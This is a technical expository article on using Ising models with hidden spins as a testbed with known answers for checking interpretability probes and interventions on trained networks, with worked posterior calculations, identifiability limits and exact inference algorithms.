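# Testing interpretability methods on Ising models with hidden spins

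## The Ising model and why interpretability needs known answers

The Ising model is a mathematical model of magnetism named after the physicist Ernst Ising, who studied it in the 1920s. It describes a collection of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to line up. Statisticians now also use it outside physics to model other two-valued variables that influence one another. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) mentions satellite images in which each point is ice or water. If an Ising model is small and its definition is known, researchers can calculate exactly the probability of any of its variables given any of the others. This makes small Ising models useful for studying neural networks, because researchers can train a network on data generated by the model and compare what they read out of the network with a known answer.

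Interpretability researchers rarely have a known answer to check their methods against. They try to work out what a trained network computes from its activations, the numbers it produces internally for each input. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from those activations. A linear probe predicts the quantity $f$ from the activation vector $a$ as $\hat f = W^\top a + b$, and researchers fit the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ on examples for which they know $f$. With a language model, however, the known $f$ is usually a fact about the world, such as a person's year of birth. Nobody has an independent record of what the model represents about that person, so a wrong reading can look like a right one.

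For example, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for birth year to the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts about named people. An ordinary least-squares probe had a mean squared error of 0.067, with birth years scaled to have variance one. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, did worse at 0.25. They then tested each probe with an intervention, which changes a network's activations during a forward pass (a single run from input to output). They took the component along the probe's direction from one person's activations, put it into another's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the first person's. The error in the decade stayed at 13.7 with the least-squares probe, the same as with no intervention, and fell to 7.1 with the ridge probe.

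So the probe that predicted birth year better had found a direction that the model hardly uses. Some of its advantage was probably overfitting, since the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they used to fit them. The researchers could attribute the failed edit to the probe because Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that editing Llama-2-7B's activations along a direction for birth year changes its output. Without that earlier result, the edit could equally have failed because no such direction exists.

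Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a general weakness. Probes detect correlations, and activations have so many dimensions that some correlations with the target will be spurious. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by other means. They also say that interpretability benchmarks should provide tests against ground-truth explanations. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, concludes that natural language offers no exact ground truth for internal states, whereas an artificial random process does.

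### Spins, couplings and temperature

An Ising model gives each of $n$ sites a spin $s_i$, a variable that takes the value +1 or −1, and specifies which pairs of sites are neighbours. The sites may form a square lattice, a chain, a tree or any other graph. The energy of a configuration is

$$H(s) = -J \sum_{(i,j)} s_i s_j ,$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $J$ is positive. A pair that agrees lowers the energy by $J$ and a pair that disagrees raises it by $J$. The Boltzmann distribution turns energies into probabilities: a configuration has probability proportional to $e^{-H(s)/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At high temperature the energy differences matter little and all configurations are almost equally likely. At low temperature the probability gathers on the few configurations with the lowest energy.

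Only the ratio $J/T$ affects these probabilities, so it is convenient to work with the coupling $K = J/T$, the strength with which two neighbouring spins favour agreement, already multiplied by inverse temperature. The distribution then reads

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(K \sum_{(i,j)} s_i s_j\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} \exp\Big(K \sum_{(i,j)} s'_i s'_j\Big).$$

If one configuration has one more disagreeing pair and one fewer agreeing pair than another, it is less likely by a factor of $e^{2K}$. Many versions of the model, including the one in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026), add an external field that pushes every spin in the same direction. The examples below omit the field.

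The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is the hard part to compute because it is a sum over all $2^n$ configurations. A 4×4 lattice has 65,536 configurations, and *Prior- and likelihood-free probabilistic inference with finite-sample calibration guarantees* (2026) uses that size for its exact calculations. The same paper treats the sum for 400 spins, which covers $2^{400}$ configurations, as infeasible. Exact calculation is therefore limited by system size, although some summation methods can handle much larger systems than plain enumeration can.

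Some probabilities do not need $Z$ at all. Suppose that every spin except $s_i$ is known. The two possible configurations share every term that does not involve $s_i$, those terms cancel, and what remains is

$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{all other spins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2K \sum_{j \sim i} s_j\big)},$$

where $j \sim i$ means that $j$ is a neighbour of $i$. This is the local Markov property: a spin depends on the rest of the system only through its neighbours. *Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* (2026) states it as conditional independence, meaning that once the neighbours are known, the other spins carry no further information about $s_i$. On a square lattice, where a spin has four neighbours, the formula gives these probabilities that it points up:

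| Coupling K | Temperature (J = 1) | Four neighbours up | Three up, one down | Two up, two down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.690 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
| 0.4407 | 2.27 | 0.971 | 0.854 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.5 |

The middle row is at the critical coupling of an infinite square lattice, $K_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.4407$, which separates two phases. Below $K_c$ the lattice is disordered, with about half the spins pointing each way, and the correlation between two spins falls off quickly with distance. Above $K_c$ the lattice is ordered, so a majority of spins point the same way and even distant spins agree more often than chance. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares iron, which settles into one of two aligned states, with non-magnetic materials, whose spins keep fluctuating at random. In an experiment on 16 or 256 spins,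 the change between phases is gradual because the lattice is finite.

The phase affects how hard a test is. Far into the ordered phase, a probe that reports only the majority direction will be right about nearly every spin, wherever the spin sits. Far into the disordered phase, even a perfect observer can say little more than that a spin has about a one-half chance of pointing up. Özönder (2025), in *Attention to Order*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on configurations with every spin visible and found lower training loss in the ordered phase. The low loss there is partly a property of the data, so it should not all be credited to the network.

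### Hidden spins and the experiment

To test interpretability methods with the Ising model, an experimenter generates complete configurations and removes some of the spins before the network receives them. The remaining spins are called visible, and the removed ones, which the experimenter keeps, are called hidden. Each hidden spin has a posterior, also called a belief, which is its exact conditional probability given the visible data so far.

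1. The experimenter defines the model, which means choosing the graph, the couplings and the spins to hide.
2. A network trains on the visible spins alone, usually by predicting the next spin or a masked one.
3. The experimenter reads the network's activations with a probe, or edits them with an intervention.
4. The experimenter compares the result with the exact conditional.

As an example, suppose three spins sit in a row with $K = 0.5$, where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are visible and $s_2$, between them, is hidden. The network receives $s_1$ and predicts $s_3$. When $s_1$ is up, the posterior probability that $s_2$ is up is $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}) = 0.731$. Marginalising, or summing over the values of the unobserved variable, gives the exact probability that $s_3$ is up as $0.731 \times 0.731 + 0.269 \times 0.269 = 0.607$. A Bayes-optimal predictor, which always outputs the exact conditional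 probability, would output 0.607, and no predictor can do better on average.

A good probe for $s_2$ should output 0.731 here. The Ising model also determines what an edit should do. If an edit makes the network's probability that $s_2$ is up equal to 1, its prediction for $s_3$ should rise from 0.607 to 0.731, and if the edit makes that probability 0, the prediction should drop to 0.269. With the birth years in Llama-2-7B, the only available target for an edit was a fact about another person, which the unedited model might have got wrong.

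The three-spin chain is still too easy to be a serious test. Its posterior depends on one visible input, so a probe that copies and rescales $s_1$ gets a perfect score. Isolated hidden spins on a lattice are similarly easy. When all four neighbours of a hidden spin are visible, its posterior is in the table above, and a probe needs only the neighbours' sum. The task becomes harder when hidden spins are neighbours of one another, or when the network receives the lattice one spin at a time and some neighbours have not yet arrived. The experimenter must then sum over all the unknown spins, which creates direct dependencies between visible spins that were not neighbours in the original graph.

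### Three kinds of ground truth

The "ground truth" in an experiment can mean the process that generated the data, the ideal inference from the data, or the algorithm that the network runs. An Ising model gives us the first two, but doesn't tell us which algorithm the network runs.

The generating process consists of the graph, the couplings and the value each hidden spin had in each sample. The ideal inference is the posterior over the hidden spins. In the three-spin chain, $s_2$ points down in 27% of the samples where $s_1$ points up, and the visible data don't show which samples those are. A perfect observer would also get $s_2$ wrong in those samples, so a probe that does so has not failed. X therefore scores probes for the sampled state separately from probes for the posterior, and reports how often an ideal observer would name the state correctly. The essay *Transformers Represent Belief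 State Geometry in their Residual Stream* makes the same distinction for transformers. A transformer that receives only the output of a hidden process has to infer the structure of that process from the data, and the essay argues that predicting well takes even more computation than inferring that structure.

The network's algorithm is the computation its trained weights carry out, and correct outputs do not determine it. A network can learn that $s_3$ is up with probability 0.607 whenever $s_1$ is up, and store this as a two-line table with no entry for $s_2$. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) faced a more elaborate version of this problem in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. They trained transformers on sequences generated from a hidden root symbol through a tree, a process for which the belief propagation algorithm gives every exact probability. The trained networks' predictions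 came close to the exact ones, and still correlated strongly with them on uniformly random sequences unlike the training data. This is good evidence that the networks compute something equivalent to the ideal inference. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also worked out by hand how a transformer with the same number of layers could carry out belief propagation, but noted that their construction is not an exact explanation of what the trained networks do.

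A probe alone does not show what a network uses. X found that a linear probe could recover the posterior from the activations of an untrained transformer about as well as from those of a trained one, so the information was available before training. An experimenter who wants to know the algorithm for certain has to build it in, for instance by compiling a known program into the weights, and so gives up ordinary training and the realistic weights it produces. Experiments on hidden spins use ordinary training, so the algorithm is unknown and interventions are the main evidence about what the network uses.

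### Where the practice comes from

Physicists were comparing networks with known quantities of the Ising model before language model interpretability was a sizeable field. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (2018), they trained a network with only four hidden neurons to tell high temperature from low, and it reached 98% accuracy. The training data were 50,000 configurations of a 32×32 lattice with every spin visible. They also found that the activation of each hidden neuron in such networks varied almost linearly with the magnetisation, the average of all the spins. They could recognise what the network had learned because magnetisation is the standard measure of order in a magnet.

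Early work on hidden spins addressed network inference rather than interpretability. *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference* (2015) divides an Ising model into a visible and a hidden part to study recordings of neurons, where an unrecorded cell may drive two recorded ones. It examines how much the hidden part distorts estimates of the couplings among the visible cells, and it involves no trained network. More recently, the preprint *Learning Coarse-Graining Transformations in the 2D Ising Model* explicitly proposed the model as a testbed for learned representations. Its main results test the network's outputs, measuring how accurately they reproduce a blurred version of the lattice.

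No published study appears to combine an Ising lattice, hidden spins, a trained transformer and exact scoring of both probes and edits. The evidence comes instead from networks trained on fully visible spins and from tasks with the same logical structure that involve hidden variables (hidden Markov models, trees and common causes). In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and emits a visible symbol each time. A chain of hidden spins, each with one visible spin attached, is a hidden Markov model with two states. The closest study to the full design is *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026), which uses an Ising model on a tree. It trains models on the 6,561 spins at the tips of the branches while the ancestor spins stay hidden, and compares the generated spins with the true process by the spread and shape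 of the distribution of their sum.

None of these tasks has become a standard. Sharkey and colleagues observed in 2025 that interpretability researchers had not agreed on which networks should serve as their field's equivalent of the fruit fly in genetics, and they warned that methods developed on toy models may fail on the systems whose safety people care about. Hidden Markov models are the strongest candidate so far, and researchers have begun to apply them to larger networks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports linear probes that recover posteriors for 40 such processes from Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the hidden state influences the generation of ordinary-looking prose, and the probe's target is the posterior of an observer with direct access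 to the model that wrote it.

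## Computing the exact probabilities of hidden spins

An experimenter who knows the couplings can compute the posterior of the hidden spins directly from the definition of conditional probability. Let $v$ stand for the values of the visible spins, let $h$ stand for one configuration of the hidden ones, and let $w(v,h) = \exp(K \sum_{(i,j)} s_i s_j)$ be their joint weight before normalisation. The posterior that a particular hidden spin $h_a$ points up is then a ratio of two sums:

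$$P(h_a = +1 \mid v) = \frac{\sum_{h \,:\, h_a = +1} w(v,h)}{\sum_{h} w(v,h)} .$$

As in the formula for a spin whose neighbours are all known, $Z$ cancels, and so does every term that involves only visible spins. This leaves a sum over the hidden spins, with $2^m$ terms for $m$ hidden spins. If the network has not yet received some of the visible spins, both sums also run over those spins.

Dunn and Roudi (2013), in *Learning and inference in a nonequilibrium Ising model with hidden nodes*, write the same ratio for a network of spins that all update together at each time step. Each hidden spin has a separate value at every step, so 20 hidden spins over 100,000 steps have $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible histories, and they had to approximate the sum. The sums in the examples below are short enough to compute in full.

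### One hidden spin with three visible neighbours

In a star, a central hidden spin $h$ is coupled to each of three visible spins with strength $K = 0.5$. The visible spins are not coupled to each other, and there is no external field. The joint weight is $\exp[K h (s_1 + s_2 + s_3)]$.

Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ both point up and the network has not yet received $s_3$. Summing over $s_3$ gives the factor $e^{K} + e^{-K}$ whichever way $h$ points, so $s_3$ drops out of the posterior:

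$$P(h = +1 \mid s_1 = s_2 = +1) = \frac{e^{2K}}{e^{2K} + e^{-2K}} = 0.881 .$$

Given $h$, the third spin agrees with it with probability 0.731, as in the three-spin chain. Marginalising over $h$ gives

$$P(s_3 = +1 \mid s_1 = s_2 = +1) = 0.881 \times 0.731 + 0.119 \times 0.269 = 0.676 .$$

If $s_3$ then arrives and also points up, the posterior for $h$ rises to 0.953. If it points down, the posterior falls to 0.731.

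The same marginalisation also gives the distribution of the three visible spins on their own. Summing the joint weight over $h = \pm 1$ leaves $2\cosh[K(s_1+s_2+s_3)]$, which takes only two values: $2\cosh 3K$ when all three spins agree and $2\cosh K$ when one differs from the other two. Now compare a triangle, in which three visible spins have couplings $K'$ to one another and there is no hidden spin. Its weight is $e^{3K'}$ when all three agree. When one differs, one pair agrees and two pairs disagree, so the weight is $e^{-K'}$. The star and the triangle have the same distribution if the ratios of these weights are equal:

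$$e^{4K'} = \frac{\cosh 3K}{\cosh K}, \qquad K' = \tfrac{1}{4} \ln \frac{2.352}{1.128} = 0.184 .$$

This $K'$ is an effective coupling, an interaction among visible spins that appears when the hidden spin is summed out. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ up, the third spin in the triangle is up with probability $1/(1+e^{-4K'}) = 0.676$, the same as in the star. In both systems, each of the two configurations where all three visible spins agree has probability 0.2051, and each of the other six has probability 0.0983.

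Physicists call this replacement the star–triangle transformation. *Iterated star-triangle transformation on inhomogeneous 2D Ising lattices* (Hilhorst, 2021) describes it as fully reversible and notes that Onsager and Wannier already used it on the two-dimensional Ising model. The three-spin chain has a simpler version, which replaces the hidden spin between the two visible ones with a single effective coupling of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$, or 0.217 at $K = 0.5$.

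### What the visible data leave undetermined

The star and the triangle give the visible spins the same distribution, so $h$ is not identifiable, meaning that no number of samples of the visible spins can show whether it exists. A network trained on these spins could therefore be Bayes-optimal with only an effective coupling of 0.184 for each pair, just as a two-line table was enough for the three-spin chain. If an experimenter looks for $h$ in such a network and doesn't find it, that doesn't mean the network is faulty.

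A probe that recovers the log-odds of $h$ perfectly may have read the network's prediction for $s_3$ and rescaled it. Given $s_1$ and $s_2$, the log-odds that $h$ points up are $2K(s_1+s_2)$ and the log-odds that $s_3$ points up are $2K'(s_1+s_2)$, so the log-odds for $h$ are always 2.72 times those for $s_3$.

The posterior also depends on assumptions that we cannot test with the visible data. Suppose that $h$ has a coupling of only 0.3 to each visible spin, and that the visible spins also have direct couplings of 0.105 to one another. Summing out $h$ still gives a total coupling of 0.184 for every visible pair, so the visible data are unchanged. But when all three visible spins point up, the exact posterior for $h$ is 0.858, compared with an exact value of 0.953 in the original star. Reversing the sign of all three star couplings also leaves the visible data unchanged, but turns a posterior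 of 0.881 into 0.119. Hilhorst points out that this sign is arbitrary, because changing it only redefines which state of the central spin counts as up.

Calling $h$ "the" ground truth is therefore misleading. Although $h$ is part of the process that generated the data, a model with a different hidden spin, or with none, would explain the data equally well.

Visible data can still exclude some hidden structures. *Free-fermion models and the two-dimensional Ising models under the zero field* (2024) writes the star–triangle relation in a form equivalent to $e^{4K'} = 4\cosh^2 K - 3$. The right-hand side is never below 1, so $K'$ can't be negative. A star alone therefore cannot produce three visible spins in which every pair tends to disagree. Hilhorst finds that strongly frustrated triangles, in which no arrangement satisfies all the couplings at once, require complex star couplings, which do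 not define an ordinary probability distribution.

A fourth visible spin changes the situation more. With four visible neighbours, summing out $h$ leaves the weight $2\cosh[K(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4)]$, which has three different values, for splits of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2. A constant and a common pair coupling can match only two of them. To match all three, the effective model needs a term that multiplies all four spins:

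$$\ln\big(2\cosh[K(s_1+\dots+s_4)]\big) = \text{const} + K_2 \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j + K_4\, s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4 ,$$

$$K_2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\ln\cosh 4K = 0.166, \qquad K_4 = \tfrac{1}{8}\big(\ln\cosh 4K - 4\ln\cosh 2K\big) = -0.051 .$$

This expansion is unique, so no pairwise model without hidden spins can reproduce the distribution. *On the Theory of Generalized Algebraic Transformations* (2010) derives the general rule by counting parameters. Without an external field, a model of $m$ visible spins with pair couplings has $1 + m(m-1)/2$ parameters, including the constant, and must match $2^{m-1}$ weights. That is enough parameters for three visible spins but not for four. With a field, there are enough for only two, so a hidden spin with three visible neighbours produces a three-body term.

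The four-body term is hard to detect in practice. The best pairwise model for the four-spin star puts 24.8% of samples in a 2–2 split, compared with 23.2% for the true model. Its average log-probability per sample is only about 0.001 lower, so it takes thousands of samples to tell the two models apart. A network with a slightly imperfect loss could easily have learned the pairwise model instead.

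A four-body term does not prove that there is a hidden spin, since the four visible spins might interact directly. A model can also contain hidden variables that the data-generating process lacked. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with couplings only between the layers. *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters* (2018) takes such a machine trained on Ising data and sums out its hidden units to get formulas for the couplings of every order among the visible units, which can then be compared with the couplings of the Ising model. The hidden units help the machine express couplings between visible spins and need not correspond to hidden spins in the magnet.

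Researchers can recover more if they make stronger assumptions. Dunn and Roudi simulated 100 spins over a million time steps, hid 10 of them and estimated all the couplings, including those between hidden spins. When they treated the number of hidden spins as unknown, their measure of fit peaked at the correct number. But they assumed the correct form of the model, and their data recorded the order of events, while the star provides only separate snapshots.

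### A 4×4 lattice with four hidden spins

The star is too small to test much more than arithmetic. The standing example from here on is a 4×4 square lattice with open edges, meaning that spins on the border have no neighbours beyond it. The inner 2×2 block is hidden:

```
v  v  v  v
v  h  h  v
v  h  h  v
v  v  v  v
```

The lattice has 65,536 joint states, made up of 4,096 visible patterns with 16 hidden configurations each. An experimenter can compute the posterior for any visible pattern by adding up 16 weights.

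The four corner spins have no effect on the posterior once all the visible spins are known. Both neighbours of a corner are visible, so its terms cancel from the ratio. Each of the other eight visible spins touches exactly one hidden spin. Every hidden spin thus has two visible neighbours and two hidden ones, and the posterior is

$$P(h \mid v) \propto \exp\Big[K(h_1h_2 + h_2h_3 + h_3h_4 + h_4h_1) + K\sum_{a=1}^{4} m_a h_a\Big],$$

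where the numbering runs around the block and $m_a$ is the sum of the two visible neighbours of $h_a$. Each $m_a$ can be −2, 0 or 2, so the 4,096 visible patterns lead to at most 81 different posteriors.

Suppose that $K = 0.5$, both visible neighbours of $h_1$ point up, and each of the other three hidden spins has one visible neighbour up and one down. The exact posterior probability of pointing up is 0.881 for $h_1$, 0.704 for each of the two hidden spins next to it, and 0.656 for the one diagonally opposite. Using only each hidden spin's visible neighbours would give 0.5 for the last three. To compute those three correctly, a network has to combine evidence from across the lattice, which it did not have to do in the star.

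Unlike the three-leaf star, this lattice produces visible data that no pairwise model of the twelve visible spins can reproduce, because summing out the hidden block creates interactions among four or more visible spins. The sign of each hidden spin is still arbitrary, since swapping up and down for that spin and reversing the sign of all its couplings leaves the visible data unchanged.

### Exact algorithms and what they cost

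Each additional unknown spin doubles the work of plain enumeration. *Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* uses this method for a system of 30 spins with a coupling between every pair, which has about 1.1 billion configurations.

Variable elimination computes the same sum more efficiently by summing over one unknown spin at a time. For each spin, it collects the terms that contain the spin, sums over the spin's two values and stores the result as a table over the other spins in those terms. In the hidden block of the 4×4 lattice, eliminating $h_1$ leaves a table over $h_2$ and $h_4$ with four entries. Eliminating $h_3$ adds another table over the same two spins, and the remaining sum has four terms.

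The largest table determines the amount of computation, and its size depends on the order in which spins are eliminated. The number of spins in that table under the best possible order is the treewidth of the graph. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for the ring of four hidden spins and $L$ for an $L \times L$ lattice. *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (Saade, 2016) describes the related junction tree algorithm, which regroups the variables into a tree. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the treewidth, and Saade considers the treewidth of regular lattices too large for the algorithm in many practical applications.

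The transfer matrix method is variable elimination row by row. It keeps a table with one entry for each configuration of the newest row, and it multiplies this table by a matrix that contains the couplings to the next row. It is cheaper still to add one spin at a time, which keeps the table at about $2^L$ entries. A visible spin has only one possible value, so it makes the table smaller. If every spin is unknown, the sizes are:

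| System | Terms in plain enumeration | Largest table in elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 lattice | 65,536 | 16 |
| 16×16 lattice | $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ | 65,536 |
| 32×32 lattice | $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 10×10×10 lattice | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ | about $10^{30}$ |
| 30 spins, every pair coupled | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{8}$ |

An ordinary computer can therefore handle a 16×16 lattice easily, even though the lattice has far too many configurations to list. At 32×32 the table needs tens of gigabytes, and the cubic lattice is infeasible. Elimination saves almost nothing when every pair of spins has a coupling.

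On a tree, belief propagation finds all the posteriors in a time proportional to the number of spins. It computes a message along each edge, in the form of a field (half the log-odds) that one spin exerts on the next. If the total field on a spin from its other neighbours is $b$, its message is

$$u = \operatorname{artanh}(\tanh K \, \tanh b) .$$

In the star, each visible spin that points up contributes a field of 0.5 to $h$. Two of them give a field of 1, so $h$ points up with probability 0.881. The message from $h$ to $s_3$ is then $\operatorname{artanh}(0.462 \times 0.762) = 0.368$, so $s_3$ points up with probability 0.676, as before.

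The method also works when each site of the tree holds several spins. Herrera, Rozikov and Velasco (2025), in *Ising Models with Hidden Markov Structure*, study a tree with one hidden and one observed spin at every site. Neighbouring observed spins also interact, which creates loops among individual spins. Herrera et al. avoid these loops by treating the two spins at a site as one variable with four states.

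The hidden block of the 4×4 lattice is a ring, so belief propagation is only approximate there. The evidence for $h_1$ travels around the ring and is counted again when it returns to $h_1$. For the visible pattern described above, belief propagation converges to 0.895, 0.712 and 0.661, while the exact posteriors are 0.881, 0.704 and 0.656. The largest error, 0.014, is enough to spoil a comparison between two good probes.

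A different shortcut works for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Kasteleyn's method turns the sum over spin configurations into a weighted count of perfect matchings, which are ways of pairing up all the vertices of a related graph along its edges. It then gives each edge a direction so that every matching contributes with the same sign, which makes the count equal to the Pfaffian of a matrix, a square root of its determinant. According to *Tractable Minor-free Generalization of Planar Zero-field Ising Models* (2019), the running time grows only as $N^{3/2}$ for a planar graph with $N$ vertices.

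The Pfaffian method normally requires zero external field (*Learning Planar Ising Models*, 2010). A field is equivalent to a coupling with one extra spin that always points up, and connecting that spin to all the others usually makes edges cross. This restriction affects models with hidden spins because a visible spin with a known value acts as a field on its hidden neighbours. *Efficient Exact Inference in Planar Ising Models* (2008) shows that the method still works if the spins with fields all border the same face of the graph, such as those on the perimeter of a grid.

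The inner block of the 4×4 lattice meets this condition. So does a larger solid block of hidden spins, because only the spins on its edge touch visible ones. The method fails if visible spins are scattered through a large hidden region, because they then exert fields throughout it. *Approximate inference on planar graphs using Loop Calculus and Belief Propagation* (2014) treats the planar model with such fields as intractable in general. An experimenter who wants exact answers on a big lattice should therefore hide either a solid block or small separate clusters, which can be enumerated one at a time.

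### Where exact calculation ends

No efficient exact method is known for large three-dimensional lattices, or for large spin glasses on general graphs. A spin glass is an Ising model whose couplings vary at random between pairs, usually with both signs. The difficulty comes from the graph rather than the random couplings, since the Pfaffian and related methods also work for a two-dimensional spin glass without a field.

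*Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* uses different reference methods on each side of this boundary. For two-dimensional spin glasses, it uses the Kac–Ward formula, another exact method for planar graphs, and a simulation method called parallel tempering. For three-dimensional ones, it uses only parallel tempering, which runs copies of the system at several temperatures and exchanges them so that a cold copy can escape a configuration where it would otherwise get stuck.

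Some quantities can still be computed exactly on large lattices. *Sampling two-dimensional spin systems with transformers* (Białas, Korcyl and colleagues, 2026) compares its networks with the exact free energy of the two-dimensional Ising model, a rescaled logarithm of $Z$ that physicists can calculate for any lattice size. But the free energy is one number for the whole lattice, so it does not give the posterior of a hidden spin for a particular visible pattern.

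Without an exact method, the experimenter has to hold the visible spins fixed, simulate the hidden ones and count how often each points up. With 10,000 independent samples, an estimate of 0.676 has a standard error of about 0.005. Reducing this to 0.001 takes about 220,000 samples, and each visible pattern needs its own simulation. If a probe's output differs from the 10,000-sample estimate by 0.003, the experimenter can't tell whether the probe or the estimate is wrong.

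Successive states of a simulation also resemble each other, so 10,000 steps contain fewer than 10,000 independent samples. Białas and colleagues list this correlation among the main limitations of Monte Carlo simulation, along with the risk that a run misses important configurations. The second problem is worse for a reference, because a run that stays among mostly-up configurations and never reaches the equally likely mostly-down ones will give a wrong answer with a small standard error. Comparing runs from different starting points helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as adding 16 weights does for the 4×4 lattice.

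### Predicting spins one at a time

Many networks receive a lattice as a sequence, usually row by row, and predict each spin from the earlier ones. The exact conditional for such a prediction is another ratio of two sums, this time over all the later spins:

$$P(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \frac{\sum_{s_{>i}} w(s_{<i}, s_i, s_{>i})}{\sum_{s_i}\sum_{s_{>i}} w(s_{<i}, s_i, s_{>i})} .$$

Even in a fully visible lattice, computing the exact probability of $s_i$ given the earlier spins means summing out the later ones, as if they were hidden. This links earlier spins that were not neighbours, just as summing out $h$ turned the star into a triangle. *Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* calls these links fill-edges and uses them to find which earlier spins are needed to predict $s_i$. An earlier spin is needed if it is a neighbour of $s_i$ or if a path connects it to $s_i$ entirely through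 later spins. The paper calls this set of spins the ordered Markov boundary.

On a fully visible 4×4 lattice, five spins precede the second spin of the second row. Two of them, the spin to its left and the spin above it, are its neighbours. The last two spins of the top row connect to it through later spins. The remaining spin is the top-left corner. Its neighbours are both earlier spins, so the exact prediction does not depend on it once the other four are known. The boundary therefore consists of the four most recent spins.

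In general, the boundary contains about $L$ spins on an $L \times L$ lattice and about $L^2$ on a cubic lattice of side $L$. The spin-glass transformer therefore restricts its attention, the mechanism through which it uses information from earlier positions, to a window of that size. This reduces computation without excluding any spin required for an exact prediction.

Hiding the inner block changes which spins a prediction needs, because the hidden spins never appear in the sequence and must be summed over until its end. For example, the third spin of the bottom row is second to last in the sequence. When the whole lattice is visible, its exact conditional probability depends on three earlier spins: the one above it, the one to its left, and the one diagonally up to its right, which connects to it through the final corner. When the block is hidden, paths through the block link the spin to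 all four sides of the lattice, so its probability depends on seven of the ten earlier visible spins, including two in the top row. A window of the previous four spins, which is enough when the lattice is fully visible, would leave out four of those seven.

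## Training a network on spins and checking what it has learned

A probe can only find a hidden spin in a network that has learned to predict the visible ones, so an experimenter has to check the predictions first. Experimenters usually train the network on one of two tasks. In masked prediction, the experimenter replaces some visible spins with a special symbol, and the network outputs a probability for each missing value. In next-spin (autoregressive) prediction, the network receives the visible spins in a fixed order and predicts each one from the earlier ones.

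### What each task requires

If all four neighbours of a masked spin are visible, a network can make Bayes-optimal predictions of that spin by adding up their values and ignoring the rest of the lattice.

Hidden neighbours make the task harder. Suppose we mask the second spin of the top row in the 4×4 lattice with the hidden inner block, at $K = 0.5$. Its neighbours are the top-left corner, a visible spin to the right and a hidden spin below. If the corner points down and the other ten visible spins point up, the two visible neighbours cancel, and a rule that uses only them gives a probability of 0.5 that the masked spin points up. But the rest of the border makes it 94% likely that the hidden neighbour points up, which raises the exact probability for the masked spin to 0.703. To output that number, the network has to do something equivalent to summing over the four hidden spins.

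Next-spin prediction requires such sums even when the whole lattice is visible, because the later spins are still unknown. Biazzo (2023), in *The autoregressive neural network architecture of the Boltzmann distribution*, wrote the exact calculation as a neural network. Without an external field, the log-odds that $s_i$ points up are

$$2\sum_{j<i} K_{ij}\, s_j + \ln \rho_i^{+} - \ln \rho_i^{-} ,$$

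where $K_{ij}$ is the coupling between spins $i$ and $j$, and $\rho_i^{\pm}$ is the partition function of the later spins with $s_i$ fixed up or down and the earlier spins acting as fields. The first term is a weighted sum of the earlier spins, and its weights are the couplings. In Biazzo's network, the first layer computes this term and a residual connection, which skips the layers in between, carries it to the output. The other two terms need a layer whose width grows as $2^{N-i}$ for $N$ spins. If every pair of spins has the same coupling, only the sum of the earlier spins matters, and about $2N^2$ parameters are enough for the whole network.

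### The lowest possible loss

Networks usually train by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the value that actually occurred. Let $c$ be the context (the spins the network receives) and let $p(s \mid c)$ be the exact conditional. Writing $-\ln q$ as $-\ln p + \ln(p/q)$ and averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(s \mid c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[-\sum_s p(s \mid c) \ln p(s \mid c)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_s p(s \mid c) \ln \frac{p(s \mid c)}{q(s \mid c)}\Big] .$$

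The first term is the entropy of the exact conditional. It doesn't depend on the network, so it is the lowest loss any predictor can reach. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the network outputs the exact conditional in every context that occurs. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024) point out the same equivalence for masked prediction in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*. An experimenter can compute both terms for a small Ising model, but nobody knows the first term for natural language, so nobody can say how much of a language model's loss is avoidable.

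The differences in loss can be small. In the star with one hidden spin, three visible spins and $K = 0.5$, a network that predicts $s_3$ from $s_1$ and $s_2$ can reach a loss as low as 0.655 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), while always answering 0.5 gives 0.693. A predictor that ignores $s_2$ can reach 0.670, so a network with that loss may never have combined the evidence from the two spins. If a probe then fails to find the posterior of the hidden spin in that network, the failure is not evidence against the probe.

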